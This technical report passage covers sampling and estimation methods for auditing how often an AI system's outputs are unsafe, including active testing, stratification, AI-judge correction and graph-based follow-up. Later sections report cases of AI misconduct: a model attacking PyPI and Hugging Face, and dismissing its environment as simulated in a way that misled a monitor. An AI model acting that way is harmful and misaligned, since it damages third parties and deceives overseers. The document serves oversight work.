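No LURE weight can then exceed 1/ε. With ε = 20%, the limit is 5, so one misbehaving output found in 200 reviews adds at most 2.5 points to the estimate. In the example with the overconfident surrogate, the standard error falls from 4.5 points to 0.57. With an accurate surrogate, the uniform share would have raised the standard error only from 0.50 to 0.51.

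*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses the same kind of mixture for estimates that combine human labels with a model's predictions. Its follow-up, *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), reports that poor uncertainty scores can make active sampling very noisy. It therefore chooses the mixture based on an estimate of how good the scores are.

### Using the similarity graph as the surrogate

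Either a block model or a Gaussian random field can be the surrogate, because each gives every unread output a probability of being unsafe or a score that can serve as one. The graph then determines where most of the reviews go, and the recorded draw probabilities keep the estimate unbiased.

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) instead uses the surrogate's predictions directly, averaging them over the whole corpus. This is called an interpolating estimator. The auditor can choose reviews by any rule, including always picking the highest-scoring output, because the reviews are only used to improve the surrogate. An active survey works in much the same way. But if the surrogate is wrong about the unread outputs, nothing corrects the estimate.

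In an earlier example, an auditor who read one typical output per template and trusted the graph estimated a rate of zero, although 1,000 of the 100,000 outputs were unsafe. If the auditor instead uses the same graph as a surrogate and makes 300 draws with a 20% uniform share, the estimate is right on average, even if the graph model gives all 1,000 unsafe outputs almost no chance of being unsafe. Its standard error is then about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.57 for 300 simple random reviews, so the wrong graph makes the audit only as precise as 60 random reviews.

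This protection keeps the estimate correct on average, but it doesn't make every error bar reliable. In the same example, the audit finds nothing unsafe 55% of the time. In those cases the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is badly misleading. The auditor can instead apply the rule of three to the 60 or so uniform draws, which gives an upper bound of about 5% on the misbehaviour rate.

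In Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' experiments, interpolation sometimes had the lowest error at the smallest labelling budgets, but its bias mattered more as the number of labels grew. LURE with a uniform share is the better default for a safety audit, since the auditor rarely has independent evidence that the graph is right.

### Tests on language models

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) tested LURE on models that classified film reviews, financial news, subjective sentences and hate speech. The models were Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, each with and without labelled examples in the prompt. LURE estimated each model's average loss, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. The surrogate was also a language model, which had 50 labelled examples in its prompt and did not change during the test.

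Across tasks, models and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error compared with random sampling was 32%. Random sampling would need almost 50% more labels to match this error. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate also worked well for testing the model ten times its size, so an auditor may not need a surrogate as capable as the system being audited.

Results were mixed on hate speech, the task most like a safety audit. When the large model had examples in its prompt, active testing with the large surrogate gave an error 5% lower than random sampling after 100 labels, but with the small surrogate the error was 14% higher. On a harder set of exam questions, active testing still usually helped, but with weak surrogates it did no better than random sampling.

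The clearest failure was on film reviews, when Berrada and colleagues used the large surrogate to test the large model. After 400 labels, the squared error was 3.4 times that of random sampling. The problem disappeared when they removed 136 sentences on which the model's loss was very high. About two thirds of those sentences had wrong labels. The likely reason for the failure is that both models were confident of the right answer, so the mislabelled sentences had a low chance of selection. When one was selected, its wrong label produced a large loss with a large weight.

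Reviewers' false alarms would similarly distort an audit's estimate. In the corpus of 10,000 outputs, wrongly labelling one unsuspicious output unsafe adds 90 to the estimated number of unsafe outputs, while the same mistake in the suspicious group adds 10. Reviewing every output labelled unsafe a second time would take little work, because there are few of them.

Berrada and colleagues also used the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the weighted labels, to judge from a single audit how far off the estimate might be. Their nominal 95% intervals for the estimator's mean squared error contained the true value 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs after the first 100 labels. Because these were not intervals for the loss itself, the figures don't show how often an interval around a misbehaviour rate would contain the true rate. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues object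 that the bootstrap treats the draws as independent when each one depends on those before it. They prove that LURE estimates are approximately normal when the number of labels is large and every unread output keeps a minimum chance of selection, and they use this result to derive an interval for the estimated quantity. The approximation may be poor when an audit's sample contains only a handful of unsafe outputs.

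LURE can also do worse than random sampling even when every label is correct. It did so on both of Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' image-classification tasks, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly.

### Dividing the corpus into groups

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that LURE was no better than uniform sampling for models that write out full answers. They attribute this to the individual weights, because a question that is hard for the tested model can dominate the estimate when the surrogate gives it a low chance of being sampled. They therefore sort the questions into groups, or strata, and sample uniformly within each, so all questions in a group have the same weight.

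The number of reviews in each group can follow Neyman allocation,

m_h ∝ N_h σ_h,

where N_h is the size of group h and σ_h is the standard deviation of its labels. This minimises the variance of the combined estimate. For yes/no labels, σ_h is √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the share of unsafe outputs in the group. In the corpus of 10,000, the rule assigns 117 reviews to the suspicious group and 83 to the others. The standard error is then 0.47 points, about the same as for the equal split. Reviewing each group in proportion to its size would give 0.91.

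Reviewing the same number of outputs from each group can give much larger errors than reviewing in proportion to group size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 labels. The typical error was 4.56 points with equal numbers per group, 2.46 with numbers proportional to group size and 2.41 with the ideal Neyman allocation. Simple random sampling would give about 2.8. Most answers were in a few large groups, so the equal split assigned too many labels to small ones. The confidence scores were often badly wrong as probabilities, but this didn't bias the estimates, because the scores only determined each answer's group.

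The auditor doesn't know σ_h in advance. Liu and colleagues ran a smaller model ten times on each question, formed five groups according to how much its answers varied, and replaced σ_h with

√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75,

where p_h is now the average share of the ten answers that agreed on the most common one. The square root is never more than 0.5, so no group gets more than 1.67 times the sampling rate of another. This mild adjustment lowered the squared error by up to 28% with 70 labels. Across four benchmarks it saved between 15% and 28% of the labels, or 22.9% on average. These tests measured accuracy on questions with definite answers, and it is unclear how much the method would save when only one output in a thousand is unsafe.

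The auditor can also use a similarity graph to form the groups, either by sorting outputs by the graph model's predicted probability or by putting the neighbours of known unsafe outputs in one group and everything else in another. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, as long as the auditor fixes the groups before drawing the sample and reviews at least one output from each.

### Correcting an AI judge's predictions

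Many developers already have an AI judge label every output. Prediction-powered inference combines those labels with a small number of human ones. If f_i is the judge's label for output i, the estimate is

(average of f over the corpus) + (average of y − f over a random sample reviewed by people).

The human reviews measure the judge's average error, and the formula removes it. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, note that survey statisticians have long known this as the difference estimator. It is unbiased however bad the judge is, but it can be less precise than an estimate that ignores the judge.

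Suppose 1% of 100,000 outputs are unsafe, and a judge flags 80% of the unsafe ones and 1% of the safe ones. The judge labels 98.8% of outputs correctly, but it makes more mistakes than there are unsafe outputs, so y − f varies more than y. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's labels by a number λ, which the auditor estimates from the human reviews. The ideal value here is about 0.44.

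| How the auditor uses 300 reviews | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the judge | 0.57 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.63 points |
| PPI++ with the ideal λ | 0.46 points |
| 50 reviews of flagged outputs, 250 of the rest | 0.31 points |

The last row uses Neyman allocation with the judge's flags as the groups. It does best because it changes which outputs people read, while the other methods only change the calculation afterwards.

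PPI++ also has to estimate λ from the same few labels. Earlier work had shown that, with enough labels, it is never worse than ignoring the predictions. Mani and colleagues prove that this isn't true of small samples. For normally distributed data with n labels, the correlation between predictions and labels must exceed

1/√(n − 2)

for PPI++ to help. This is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.06 for 300. The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.59, which sounds ample, but labels that are nearly all 0 are far from normally distributed. A random sample of 300 contains about three unsafe outputs, and the estimate of λ rests on those three. If the sample contains none, the estimated λ is zero, and PPI++ gives a misbehaviour rate of 0% however many outputs the judge has flagged. Mani and colleagues also show that estimating λ and the rate from the same labels introduces bias and tends to make the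 intervals too narrow. Using separate halves of the labels for the two tasks avoids the bias, but raises the correlation needed.

Another approach is to measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct every later result. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that this can fail badly when the error rates depend on what the judge is reading. It cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of transcripts but only 18–48% in the longest. In the paper's own partly simulated test of four agents, the fixed correction was wrong by up to 24.5 points, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time.

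Ameur and colleagues recommend random human reviews with known probabilities instead. Their estimate is the average over the whole corpus of

f_i + (R_i/π_i)(y_i − f_i),

where R_i is 1 if people reviewed output i and 0 if not. With all predictions set to zero, this is the weighted estimate from the start of the section. With equal inclusion probabilities, it is prediction-powered inference. In the same test, its largest bias was below 0.3 points and its intervals held about 94–95% of the time. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues make the same kind of correction to LURE, and on their regression tasks this had a lower error than random sampling, LURE or interpolation at all but the smallest budgets.

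A graph model can therefore help both to choose the outputs and to predict their labels. But the prediction f_i must not use output i's own label. Graph models normally set a reviewed output's prediction to its label, which would make y_i − f_i zero for every review and remove the correction. The auditor should save each output's prediction just before its review and use that as f_i.

### Reviewing in waves and stopping early

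A small random pilot can show where more reviews would help. Ameur and colleagues use one to estimate how variable the labels are in each part of the corpus, and then set the inclusion probabilities for a second wave. In their simulations, even with 500,000 agent runs, the variance was only about 5% lower than with uniform review.

*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) found a larger gain when estimating how much grant money to US universities was for research, using 121,070 grant descriptions. With a budget of 100 labels, including the pilot, a two-wave design had a 42% lower error than sampling grants in proportion to their size. Pure Neyman allocation did worse than size-proportional sampling when the predictions were poorly calibrated. Its intervals also contained the true total too rarely without a minimum inclusion probability.

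Reviewing in waves doesn't make it valid to keep checking an ordinary 95% interval and stop when it looks good. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits with a check after every agent run, up to 3,000 runs. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, which uses wider intervals designed to hold at every check at once, did so in 99.5%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) constructs such sequences for human audits of AI-generated labels. Ameur and colleagues' version assumes independent tasks and an agent that doesn't change, so it doesn't directly cover an audit of a small corpus in which no output is reviewed twice.

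Stopping early also changes which outputs people should read. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, study how to decide with few labels whether an update made a model better or worse. Neyman allocation needed more labels as the AI judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, because it rarely checked cases where the judge was confident. If the judge was wrong about one of those cases, its label could have a huge weight, and evidence accumulates slowly in a test that allows for this possibility. Zhou and colleagues instead set each case's minimum chance of review according to how far its true label could fall below the prediction. An auditor trying to show that misbehaviour is rare would worry instead that an output's label could be far above its prediction, so the minimum would be highest for the outputs that look safest.

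The same weights can support continuous monitoring. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, send every low-confidence decision to a reviewer and spot-check a random sample of the rest. They use the weighted results to adjust the confidence threshold so that the share of errors that escape review stays near a chosen target. Their guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With a 2% spot check, the bound on the gap between the actual share and the target is more than 50 divided by the expected number of errors. A system expected to make 100 errors could therefore miss its target by 50 percentage points without violating the guarantee.

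Sampling error may not be the largest source of uncertainty. Three people independently read 651 of Koomullil's grant descriptions using the same written instructions. The choice of reader changed the estimated total by $3.93 billion, which was 2.7 times the sampling interval. If reviewers disagree that much about what counts as unsafe, an auditor would gain more from clearer instructions than from better draw probabilities.

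## Error bars when outputs in a group behave alike

Correlated labels can make an error bar too narrow, depending on what the auditor wants to estimate. Suppose an auditor draws 300 outputs at random from a fixed corpus to estimate that corpus's misbehaviour rate. The labels are fixed and only the draw is random, so the usual standard error is right even if outputs in the same group have similar labels. If the auditor instead wants to estimate how often the system will misbehave on new prompts or in new environments, the corpus is itself a sample, and the standard error should account for the correlation.

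### The corpus and the outputs still to come

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) demonstrate this with a simulation in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*. They created 10 million units in 100 equal groups and gave half of the units a treatment, whose effect was +1 in half the groups and −1 in the rest. They then drew 1% of the units at random, estimated the average effect, and repeated this 10,000 times. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average of zero 95% of the time. Intervals that allowed for correlation within groups were about seven times as wide and contained zero every time.

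The wider intervals were unnecessary because every group in the population was in the sample. They would have been right if the 100 groups had been randomly selected from 1,000 and the question had been about all 1,000. The data look the same in both cases, so an auditor has to choose the error bar based on how the outputs were sampled and what the result is meant to cover.

The table applies this to the earlier corpus of 1,000 templates, 10 of which are wholly unsafe. The figures in the last column depend on the assumption that the 1,000 templates are a random sample of those the system will encounter in future.

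| Random reviews | Standard error for this corpus | Standard error for new templates |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.57 points | 0.65 points |
| 3,000 | 0.18 points | 0.36 points |
| All 100,000 | 0 | 0.31 points |

More reviews soon stop helping with the second question. The auditor would need outputs from 4,000 templates to halve the remaining 0.31 points. Reading one output from each of 300 templates gives a standard error of 0.48 points for the corpus and 0.57 points for new templates.

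*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI benchmarks. According to ExecutiveGov, the paper's "benchmark accuracy" covers a fixed set of questions, while "generalized accuracy" covers a broader population of similar ones. An audit report should similarly state which misbehaviour rate its interval is for.

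Groups matter for the fixed corpus too if the auditor samples whole groups, as in the earlier plan of reading three complete templates.

### Adding up each group before squaring

PPI++ combines an AI judge's labels for every output with human labels for a few, and normally treats outputs as independent. Broska and Howes's Cluster-Robust PPI++ extends it to grouped outputs and also works when people label only part of a group. An earlier version for grouped data required people to label all of a group or none of it.

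The estimate itself has the same form as before, and the main change is to its standard error. For each group g, the auditor calculates two sums:

ε_g = sum of (y_i − estimated rate) over the labelled outputs,

Z_g = sum of (f_i − f̄) over the labelled outputs − r × sum of (f_i − f̄) over the unlabelled ones.

Here y_i is the human label, f_i is the judge's label, f̄ is the average of the judge's labels, and r is the number of labelled outputs in the corpus divided by the number of unlabelled ones. The estimated variance of the misbehaviour rate is

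(1/n²) × Σ (ε_g − λZ_g)²,

where n is the number of human labels, λ is the weight given to the judge, and the sum covers all groups. If people happened to label outputs that the judge considers unusually bad, Z_g is high and ε_g probably is too. Subtracting λZ_g removes some of this chance variation. The best λ is the covariance of ε_g and Z_g divided by the variance of Z_g, both calculated across groups.

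This standard error accounts for correlation by adding the outputs' deviations within each group before squaring the total, so errors in the same direction build up. An ordinary standard error squares each output's deviation before adding.

Suppose an auditor ignores the judge (λ = 0) and reads ten outputs from each of 300 random templates. All ten outputs are unsafe in three templates and safe in the rest, so the estimated rate is 1%. The ten deviations from that rate add up to 9.9 in an unsafe template and −0.1 in a safe one, or about 98 and 0.01 when squared. Summing these squares over all 300 templates gives about 297. Dividing by 3,000² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.57 percentage points, the same as for 300 independent reviews, whereas the ordinary formula would give 0.18.

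The standard error of 0.57 is right for new templates. It is slightly too large for the corpus itself, because the method assumes the groups come from a much larger population, but the auditor sampled 30% of the templates.

### How to spread the labels

Broska and Howes also give a formula for comparing review plans before anyone starts reading. Without a judge, the variance of the estimated rate is

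[S + (μ + η(1 − μ))D] / (κ²Gμ).

There are G groups with an average of κ outputs each, and people label a share μ of the outputs. S is the sum of squared deviations within a group, averaged over groups. D is the sum of the products of deviations for all pairs of different outputs within a group, also averaged over groups. The auditor controls η, the correlation between the choices to label two outputs in the same group. η is 0 if the auditor chooses outputs independently and 1 if the auditor always labels whole groups.

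When μ is small, D is multiplied by a number close to 0 under independent choice and by exactly 1 under whole-group labelling. In the template corpus, S is 0.99 and D is about 98. With 300 reviews, the standard error for new templates is 0.65 points if η is 0 and 5.7 points if η is 1. With half the corpus labelled, the standard errors are 0.32 and 0.44 points, so the choice matters much less.

The auditor can estimate S and D from a pilot, but estimating D requires at least two labelled outputs in some of the groups. A small pilot can also give impossible estimates, such as a negative variance.

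### The test on television news

In their test on Japanese television news, Broska and Howes treated the broadcasts as a sample from a wider population. They ran 2,500 trials of each plan. In each trial, they drew 2,266 broadcasts with replacement, revealed some of the human labels, and estimated how often the prime minister was on screen. A face-recognition system supplied the predictions. The true share was 10.9%.

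| Frames labelled | Ordinary 95% intervals containing the truth | Cluster-robust intervals containing the truth | Typical error, labels only | Typical error, Cluster-Robust PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, in whole broadcasts | 27% | 88% | 3.18 points | 1.36 points |
| 5%, chosen singly | 54% | 95% | 0.88 points | 0.73 points |
| 95%, in whole broadcasts | 26% | 95% | 0.71 points | 0.70 points |
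| 95%, chosen singly | 28% | 95% | 0.69 points | 0.69 points |

Across all the plans, the ordinary PPI++ intervals contained the true share 25–54% of the time. When frames were chosen individually, the intervals became less reliable as people labelled more, because they kept shrinking while the error stayed at around 0.7 points. That error came from which broadcasts were in the sample, so more labels from the same broadcasts couldn't reduce it. Someone who wanted the rate for only these 67,062 frames wouldn't have this problem, and the ordinary intervals would be suitable if they had chosen frames individually.

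The predictions helped most when people labelled a few whole broadcasts, where they more than halved the error. But they were a poor substitute for labels. The face-recognition system missed 18% of the prime minister's appearances, and intervals based on its output alone contained the true share only about 20% of the time, even with group-level standard errors, which widen an interval but don't move its centre.

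The corrected method's one weak result, 88%, came from the plan with the fewest labelled broadcasts. When Broska and Howes compared two political periods under the same plan, people had labelled only about 15 broadcasts from the later period, and the intervals contained the true difference 81% of the time.

Even a large audit has this shortage when misbehaviour is rare. In the example with 300 templates, if 1% of all templates are unsafe, the sample contains three unsafe ones on average. The nominal 95% interval then contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, mainly because it is too low when the sample has one unsafe template or none. The auditor could instead treat each template as a single observation and use an exact interval for a proportion.

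### Why following up a finding breaks the method

Cluster-Robust PPI++ requires many groups that are independent of one another. Every output in a group must also have the same chance of being labelled, and that chance can't depend on the labels or the predictions. Broska and Howes point out that this rules out using the predictions or labels already collected to choose which outputs to label.

If an auditor reads the neighbours of each unsafe output they find, the share of unsafe outputs among those reviewed can overstate the true rate, and no adjustment to the standard error can correct this. Suppose a corpus of 10,000 outputs contains 50 unsafe ones, all in one linked set, so the true rate is 0.5%. The auditor reviews 200 random outputs and, after finding an unsafe one, keeps reading neighbours until they have found the whole set. An unsafe output then has about a 64% chance of being reviewed,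 while a safe output with no unsafe neighbours has a 2% chance. The share of unsafe outputs among all those reviewed averages about 13%, or 26 times the true rate.

### Sampling designed for follow-up

Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, developed estimates for exactly this way of searching, with rare birds, mineral deposits and infectious diseases in mind. In an audit, it would work as follows:

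1. Review a simple random sample.
2. For each unsafe output, review all its neighbours.
3. If any of those are unsafe, review their neighbours too, and continue until there are no new unsafe outputs to follow.

An auditor who draws any member of a linked set of unsafe outputs will find all the others. The auditor only follows up unsafe outputs, so drawing one of the set's safe neighbours does not lead to the set.

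The graph has to stay the same throughout, so the auditor can't add or remove edges in response to verdicts. Edges must also work in both directions.

One of Thompson's estimates replaces each initial label with the average label of its linked set, then averages over the initial sample. *Better understanding of the multivariate hypergeometric distribution* (2021) describes this as locally flattening the population. With yes/no labels, flattening changes nothing, because every output in a linked set is unsafe and the average is 1. The estimate is therefore the share of unsafe outputs in the initial sample, and follow-up reviews don't improve it. Follow-up reviews can help if the labels are severity scores, which may vary within a set.

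Thompson's other estimate does use the follow-up reviews. If the auditor draws n₁ of the N outputs at first, the chance of finding a linked set of m is

π = 1 − C(N − m, n₁) / C(N, n₁),

where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b items from a. The estimated misbehaviour rate is the sum of m/π over the sets found, divided by N. This is the familiar weighting by inclusion probability, applied to whole sets. Zhang (2020), in *Sampling designs for epidemic prevalence estimation*, explains that the inclusion probabilities of safe neighbours are often impossible to calculate but don't matter, because a label of 0 adds nothing to the total.

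In the example, π is about 0.64. If the auditor finds the set, the estimate is 50/0.64 outputs, or 0.79% of the corpus. Otherwise it is zero. The estimate averages 0.5%, the true rate, and its standard deviation is 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for the initial 200 reviews alone.

Neither possible estimate has a useful 95% interval. If reviewers find the set, Thompson's variance formula gives a standard error of 0.47 percentage points and an interval from below zero to 1.7%. If they miss it, which happens 36% of the time, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. The first 200 outputs are still a simple random sample, so if none of them is unsafe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the unsafe rate.

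### When the extra reviews are worth it

Following links uses reviews that the auditor could have used on more random draws. In the example, the audit needs about 231 reviews on average if the set has no safe neighbours. That many random reviews would give a standard error of 0.46 points, which is larger than the error from following links. But the auditor also has to read each safe neighbour to learn that it is safe. If the set has more than about 170 safe neighbours, random review gives a smaller error for the same number of reviews.

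Thompson's example with yes/no labels used 400 squares of land, 21 of them occupied. The inclusion-probability estimate did worse than random sampling of the same total size until the initial sample reached about 50 squares, an eighth of the area. With 100 initial squares, its variance was about half that of random sampling.

Zhang tested the method on a simulated population of 100,000 people, 1% of whom were infected, which is much like this report's usual corpus. The table gives standard errors as a share of the true rate. The last column uses the standard formula for a random sample of the same total size.

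| Size of each linked set | Initial random draws | Average total reviews | Standard error with follow-up | Standard error with random review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,631 | 24% | 24% |
| 100 | 2,420 | 3,306 | 10% | 17% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,944 | 2% | 13% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 5,352 | 12% | 13% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 5,048 | 14% | 14% |

Even these results are favourable to follow-up. In the first row, 1,000 initial draws and roughly 620 further infected people account for nearly all the reviews, leaving almost none for healthy contacts.

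The initial sample has to be large enough to find most of the sets. With 300 draws from this population, the auditor would find each set of 100 about a quarter of the time. Following links would raise the average total to about 556 reviews and give a standard error of 53% of the true rate, compared with 42% for 556 random reviews. An auditor with a few hundred reviews should therefore follow links to learn about a fault, but shouldn't expect a better estimate of the rate.

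Zhang found a larger benefit from also doubling infected people's chance of being in the initial sample. With 1,000 initial draws and sets of 100, this reduced the standard error from 24% to 13%, with about 1,840 reviews in total. An auditor could try to use a surrogate model to give unsafe outputs a higher chance of being in the initial sample. The chance of finding a set is then approximately one minus the product of its members' chances of being missed.

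The total number of reviews is also unpredictable. A faulty environment could produce thousands of linked unsafe outputs, and an auditor who runs out of budget halfway through won't know m, so can't calculate π. Zhang suggests following only links stronger than a chosen threshold, or limiting the rounds of follow-up. Limiting the rounds means that some of the unsafe outputs found can't count towards the estimate.

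### Groups that overlap or never quite separate

For claims about future outputs, a group-level standard error needs groups that are nearly independent, and a similarity graph may not contain any. Leung (2021), in *Network Cluster-Robust Inference*, measures how well separated a group is by its conductance:

conductance = (edges leaving the group) / (total degree of its nodes).

If 20% of the neighbours of a group's outputs belong to other groups, the group's conductance is 0.2. Leung recommends using group-level methods only if there are at least five large groups and none has a conductance above about 0.1.

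A graph can fail this test even if it has real groups. Leung simulated a stochastic block model with ten groups of 100 nodes, where about two thirds of each node's edges stayed within its group. The graph was still too interconnected to divide into several large, well-separated parts. In other simulations, with random graphs that matched the number of friends each pupil had in real schools, the best available groups had a conductance of about 0.6. A significance test that should have rejected a true hypothesis 5% of the time did so about 25% of the time, and larger samples didn't help.

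The auditor can sometimes solve the problem by using fewer, larger groups. Leung suggests this for Aral and Nicolaides's study of 1.1 million runners, which used 15,144 groups with a conductance of roughly 0.2.

Another option is a HAC estimator, which doesn't need groups. It multiplies the deviations of every pair of outputs within a chosen number of links of each other, then adds the products. On the same school-like graphs, tests using it rejected the true hypothesis 7.6% of the time with 350 nodes and 6.3% with 1,375. It was less accurate than group-level methods on small graphs with well-separated groups.

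HAC estimators assume that correlation fades as outputs get further apart in the graph. This may be reasonable for text similarity, but a fault in a checkpoint can affect outputs with nothing else in common. If every checkpoint runs every template, grouping by either checkpoint or template leaves correlated outputs in different groups. Broska and Howes's method handles only one kind of grouping at a time, and they leave crossed groups to future work.

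Sometimes there are too few groups for any of these methods. Anthropic's replications covered eight models but only three scenarios, so they provide only three observations for a claim about how the models would behave in a new kind of scenario. The problem is worse for the attack on Hugging Face, because the message board connected about 1,200 agents. A random sample of those agents could provide an estimate, with a valid error bar, of the share that joined the attack. But all 1,200 are closer to a single observation for predicting what agents would do in another launch.

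## Where the graph misleads the auditor

A similarity graph is reliable only if similar outputs share labels, the groups stay the same, the corpus is complete, the graph includes every important link and the labels are correct. Any of these assumptions can fail for AI outputs. Several tests of these assumptions use a holdout, a random sample of outputs that reviewers label but the auditor keeps out of the graph model.

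### Similar outputs with different labels

Two long transcripts can be identical up to the action that makes one of them unsafe. Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5 from key decision points in the transcript of its PyPI attack. The model took the next step in about 77% of reruns and held back in the rest. The original run lasted many hours, so one step would barely change an embedding of the whole transcript, and the graph would make the versions with and without that step neighbours.

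Closeness to known safe outputs can also be weak evidence that an output is safe. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) scored responses by how close they were to the average embedding of safe examples. Across four embedding models, this score predicted safety poorly or tended to rank unsafe responses above safe ones, and simple style features did better. Adding a second set of responses for comparison improved the ranking, but an unlabelled set helped only to the extent that it contained unsafe responses. An auditor who has not yet found an unsafe output may therefore learn little from an output's resemblance to safe ones.

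Embeddings can separate unsafe responses from safe ones better when all the responses answer the same prompt. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) plotted 1,024 responses to each of three safety-critical prompts and found that unsafe responses mostly lay apart from safe ones, although they overlapped more for one prompt. Across prompts, differences in subject may hide this separation.

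Linking responses because they share a prompt can connect harmful responses to safe ones. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses, of which 3.66% were harmful. For 43 prompts, all three models from Google's Gemma family gave harmful responses and no model from another family did. Linking only responses that share both a prompt and a model family would keep these harmful responses separate from the safe ones.

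The opposite mistake is to leave out edges between outputs that look different but share a cause, such as a faulty environment. The auditor can add these edges by connecting outputs with the same origin. To test any kind of edge, the auditor can check whether neighbours in a random sample agree more often than they would by chance, as described below.

If the test gives a weak result, the auditor can estimate from the data how much to rely on the graph. *Structure and inference in annotated networks* (2015) presents a method that learns how closely a network's groups match information about its nodes, and ignores the network or the node information if it is uninformative. Even a better algorithm would need this check, because Peel and colleagues prove that every method for finding groups in networks has the same accuracy when averaged over all possible problems, so a method does well only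 where its assumptions fit.

### Groups that change during the audit

A verdict on one version of a model may not apply to the next. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag tests, Mythos 5.1 did severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5. Behaviour also changes within a single training run. Claude Opus 5's median score for bending evidence to justify its actions fell from 5 early in reinforcement learning to 1 by the middle, on Anthropic's scale from 1 (best) to 10.

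If reviewers find a fault in an environment and the developer fixes it, the old unsafe verdicts will make the environment's new outputs look too dangerous. If an update introduces a fault, the old safe verdicts will make the new outputs look too safe. Suppose 300 random reviews find nothing unsafe, but only 40 of the reviewed outputs came after an update. The upper bound on the misbehaviour rate is about 1% for the whole corpus, but about 7% for the new version.

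To test whether the rate of unsafe outputs in a group has changed, the auditor can compare random samples of the group's outputs from before and after each update. Suppose reviewers find 10 unsafe outputs among 100 from before an update and 2 among 100 from after it. If the rate had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the corpus at a stated date and limit the estimate to the outputs in it. For later outputs, the auditor can give each version its own group, reduce the weight of edges between versions and draw a new random sample.

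### Outputs missing from the corpus

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. No selection rule, including random sampling, can reach an output that isn't on the auditor's list. Suppose a system has produced 100,000 outputs but the list contains only 90,000. If 300 random reviews from the list are all safe, the upper bound on the list's unsafe rate is about 1%. But if the missing 10,000 were all unsafe, the overall rate could be as high as 10.9%.

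To check the list, the auditor needs records from a different source, such as billing data or server logs. If the auditor picks 200 runs at random from the server logs and finds all of them in the corpus, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 1.5% of logged runs are missing. METR's check of messages from the agents' message board followed this logic. The check would still miss a run that appears in neither source, so it is best to build the corpus from the most complete log available before anyone searches for misbehaviour.

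### Links the graph lacks

Some outputs influence one another in ways the graph doesn't record, as the agents' outputs did through their message board. Others share a cause that the auditor didn't use to draw edges. In the Gemma example, a graph that joins responses only by prompt has no link between two Gemma failures on different prompts. The auditor will then miss useful leads, and an error bar for future outputs will be too narrow if it is calculated as though those failures were independent.

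To find missing links, the auditor can subtract the model's predicted probability from each holdout label and check whether large differences share a checkpoint, user, tool or date. Suppose 20 checkpoints each produced an equal share of the corpus, and a random sample contains three unsafe outputs that the model had predicted to be safe. If all three came from the same checkpoint, the auditor should suspect that checkpoint, because this would happen by chance in about one in 400 such samples. An auditor who checks many attributes will find some coincidences, so they should test the pattern on a second sample.

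Adding edges for that checkpoint and using larger groups when calculating the error bar fixes this, but only for causes that somebody recorded. Developers should therefore log communication between agents, including any files the agents share. If the auditor suspects an unrecorded cause, it is safer to limit the claim to the existing corpus, because the error bar from a simple random sample of that corpus doesn't depend on the links.

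### Mistakes that follow the edges

Someone who misjudges one output will probably misjudge similar ones. As described earlier, Mythos 5's claims that its surroundings were simulated misled one of Anthropic's monitors. In Anthropic's later replications, Mythos 5 described the situation as at least partly fake in every run where it did severe harm. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. A judge that accepts such arguments would probably misjudge whole groups of transcripts.

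Kumar and Hemachandra (2025), in *EDN*, modelled errors that spread along edges. In one version, each edge is faulty with probability ρ, and a single faulty edge is enough to change a node's label. The chance that a node with d edges has a wrong label is then

1 − (1 − ρ)^d.

With ρ = 1%, the chance of a mistake is 1% for an output with one neighbour, 9.6% for one with ten and about 40% for one with 50. Mistakes are therefore most common among well-connected outputs, which many selection rules choose first.

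In tests on a network of scientific papers with 45% of labels wrong, a standard graph neural network was 52% accurate when the errors were independent and 44% accurate when they were correlated. With 5% of labels wrong, the gap was less than two percentage points. In another version of the correlated errors, a label changed only if at least half of a node's edges were faulty, and these errors did about as much harm as independent ones. Kumar and Hemachandra generated the errors artificially, so it is unclear how closely real reviewers' mistakes follow either pattern.

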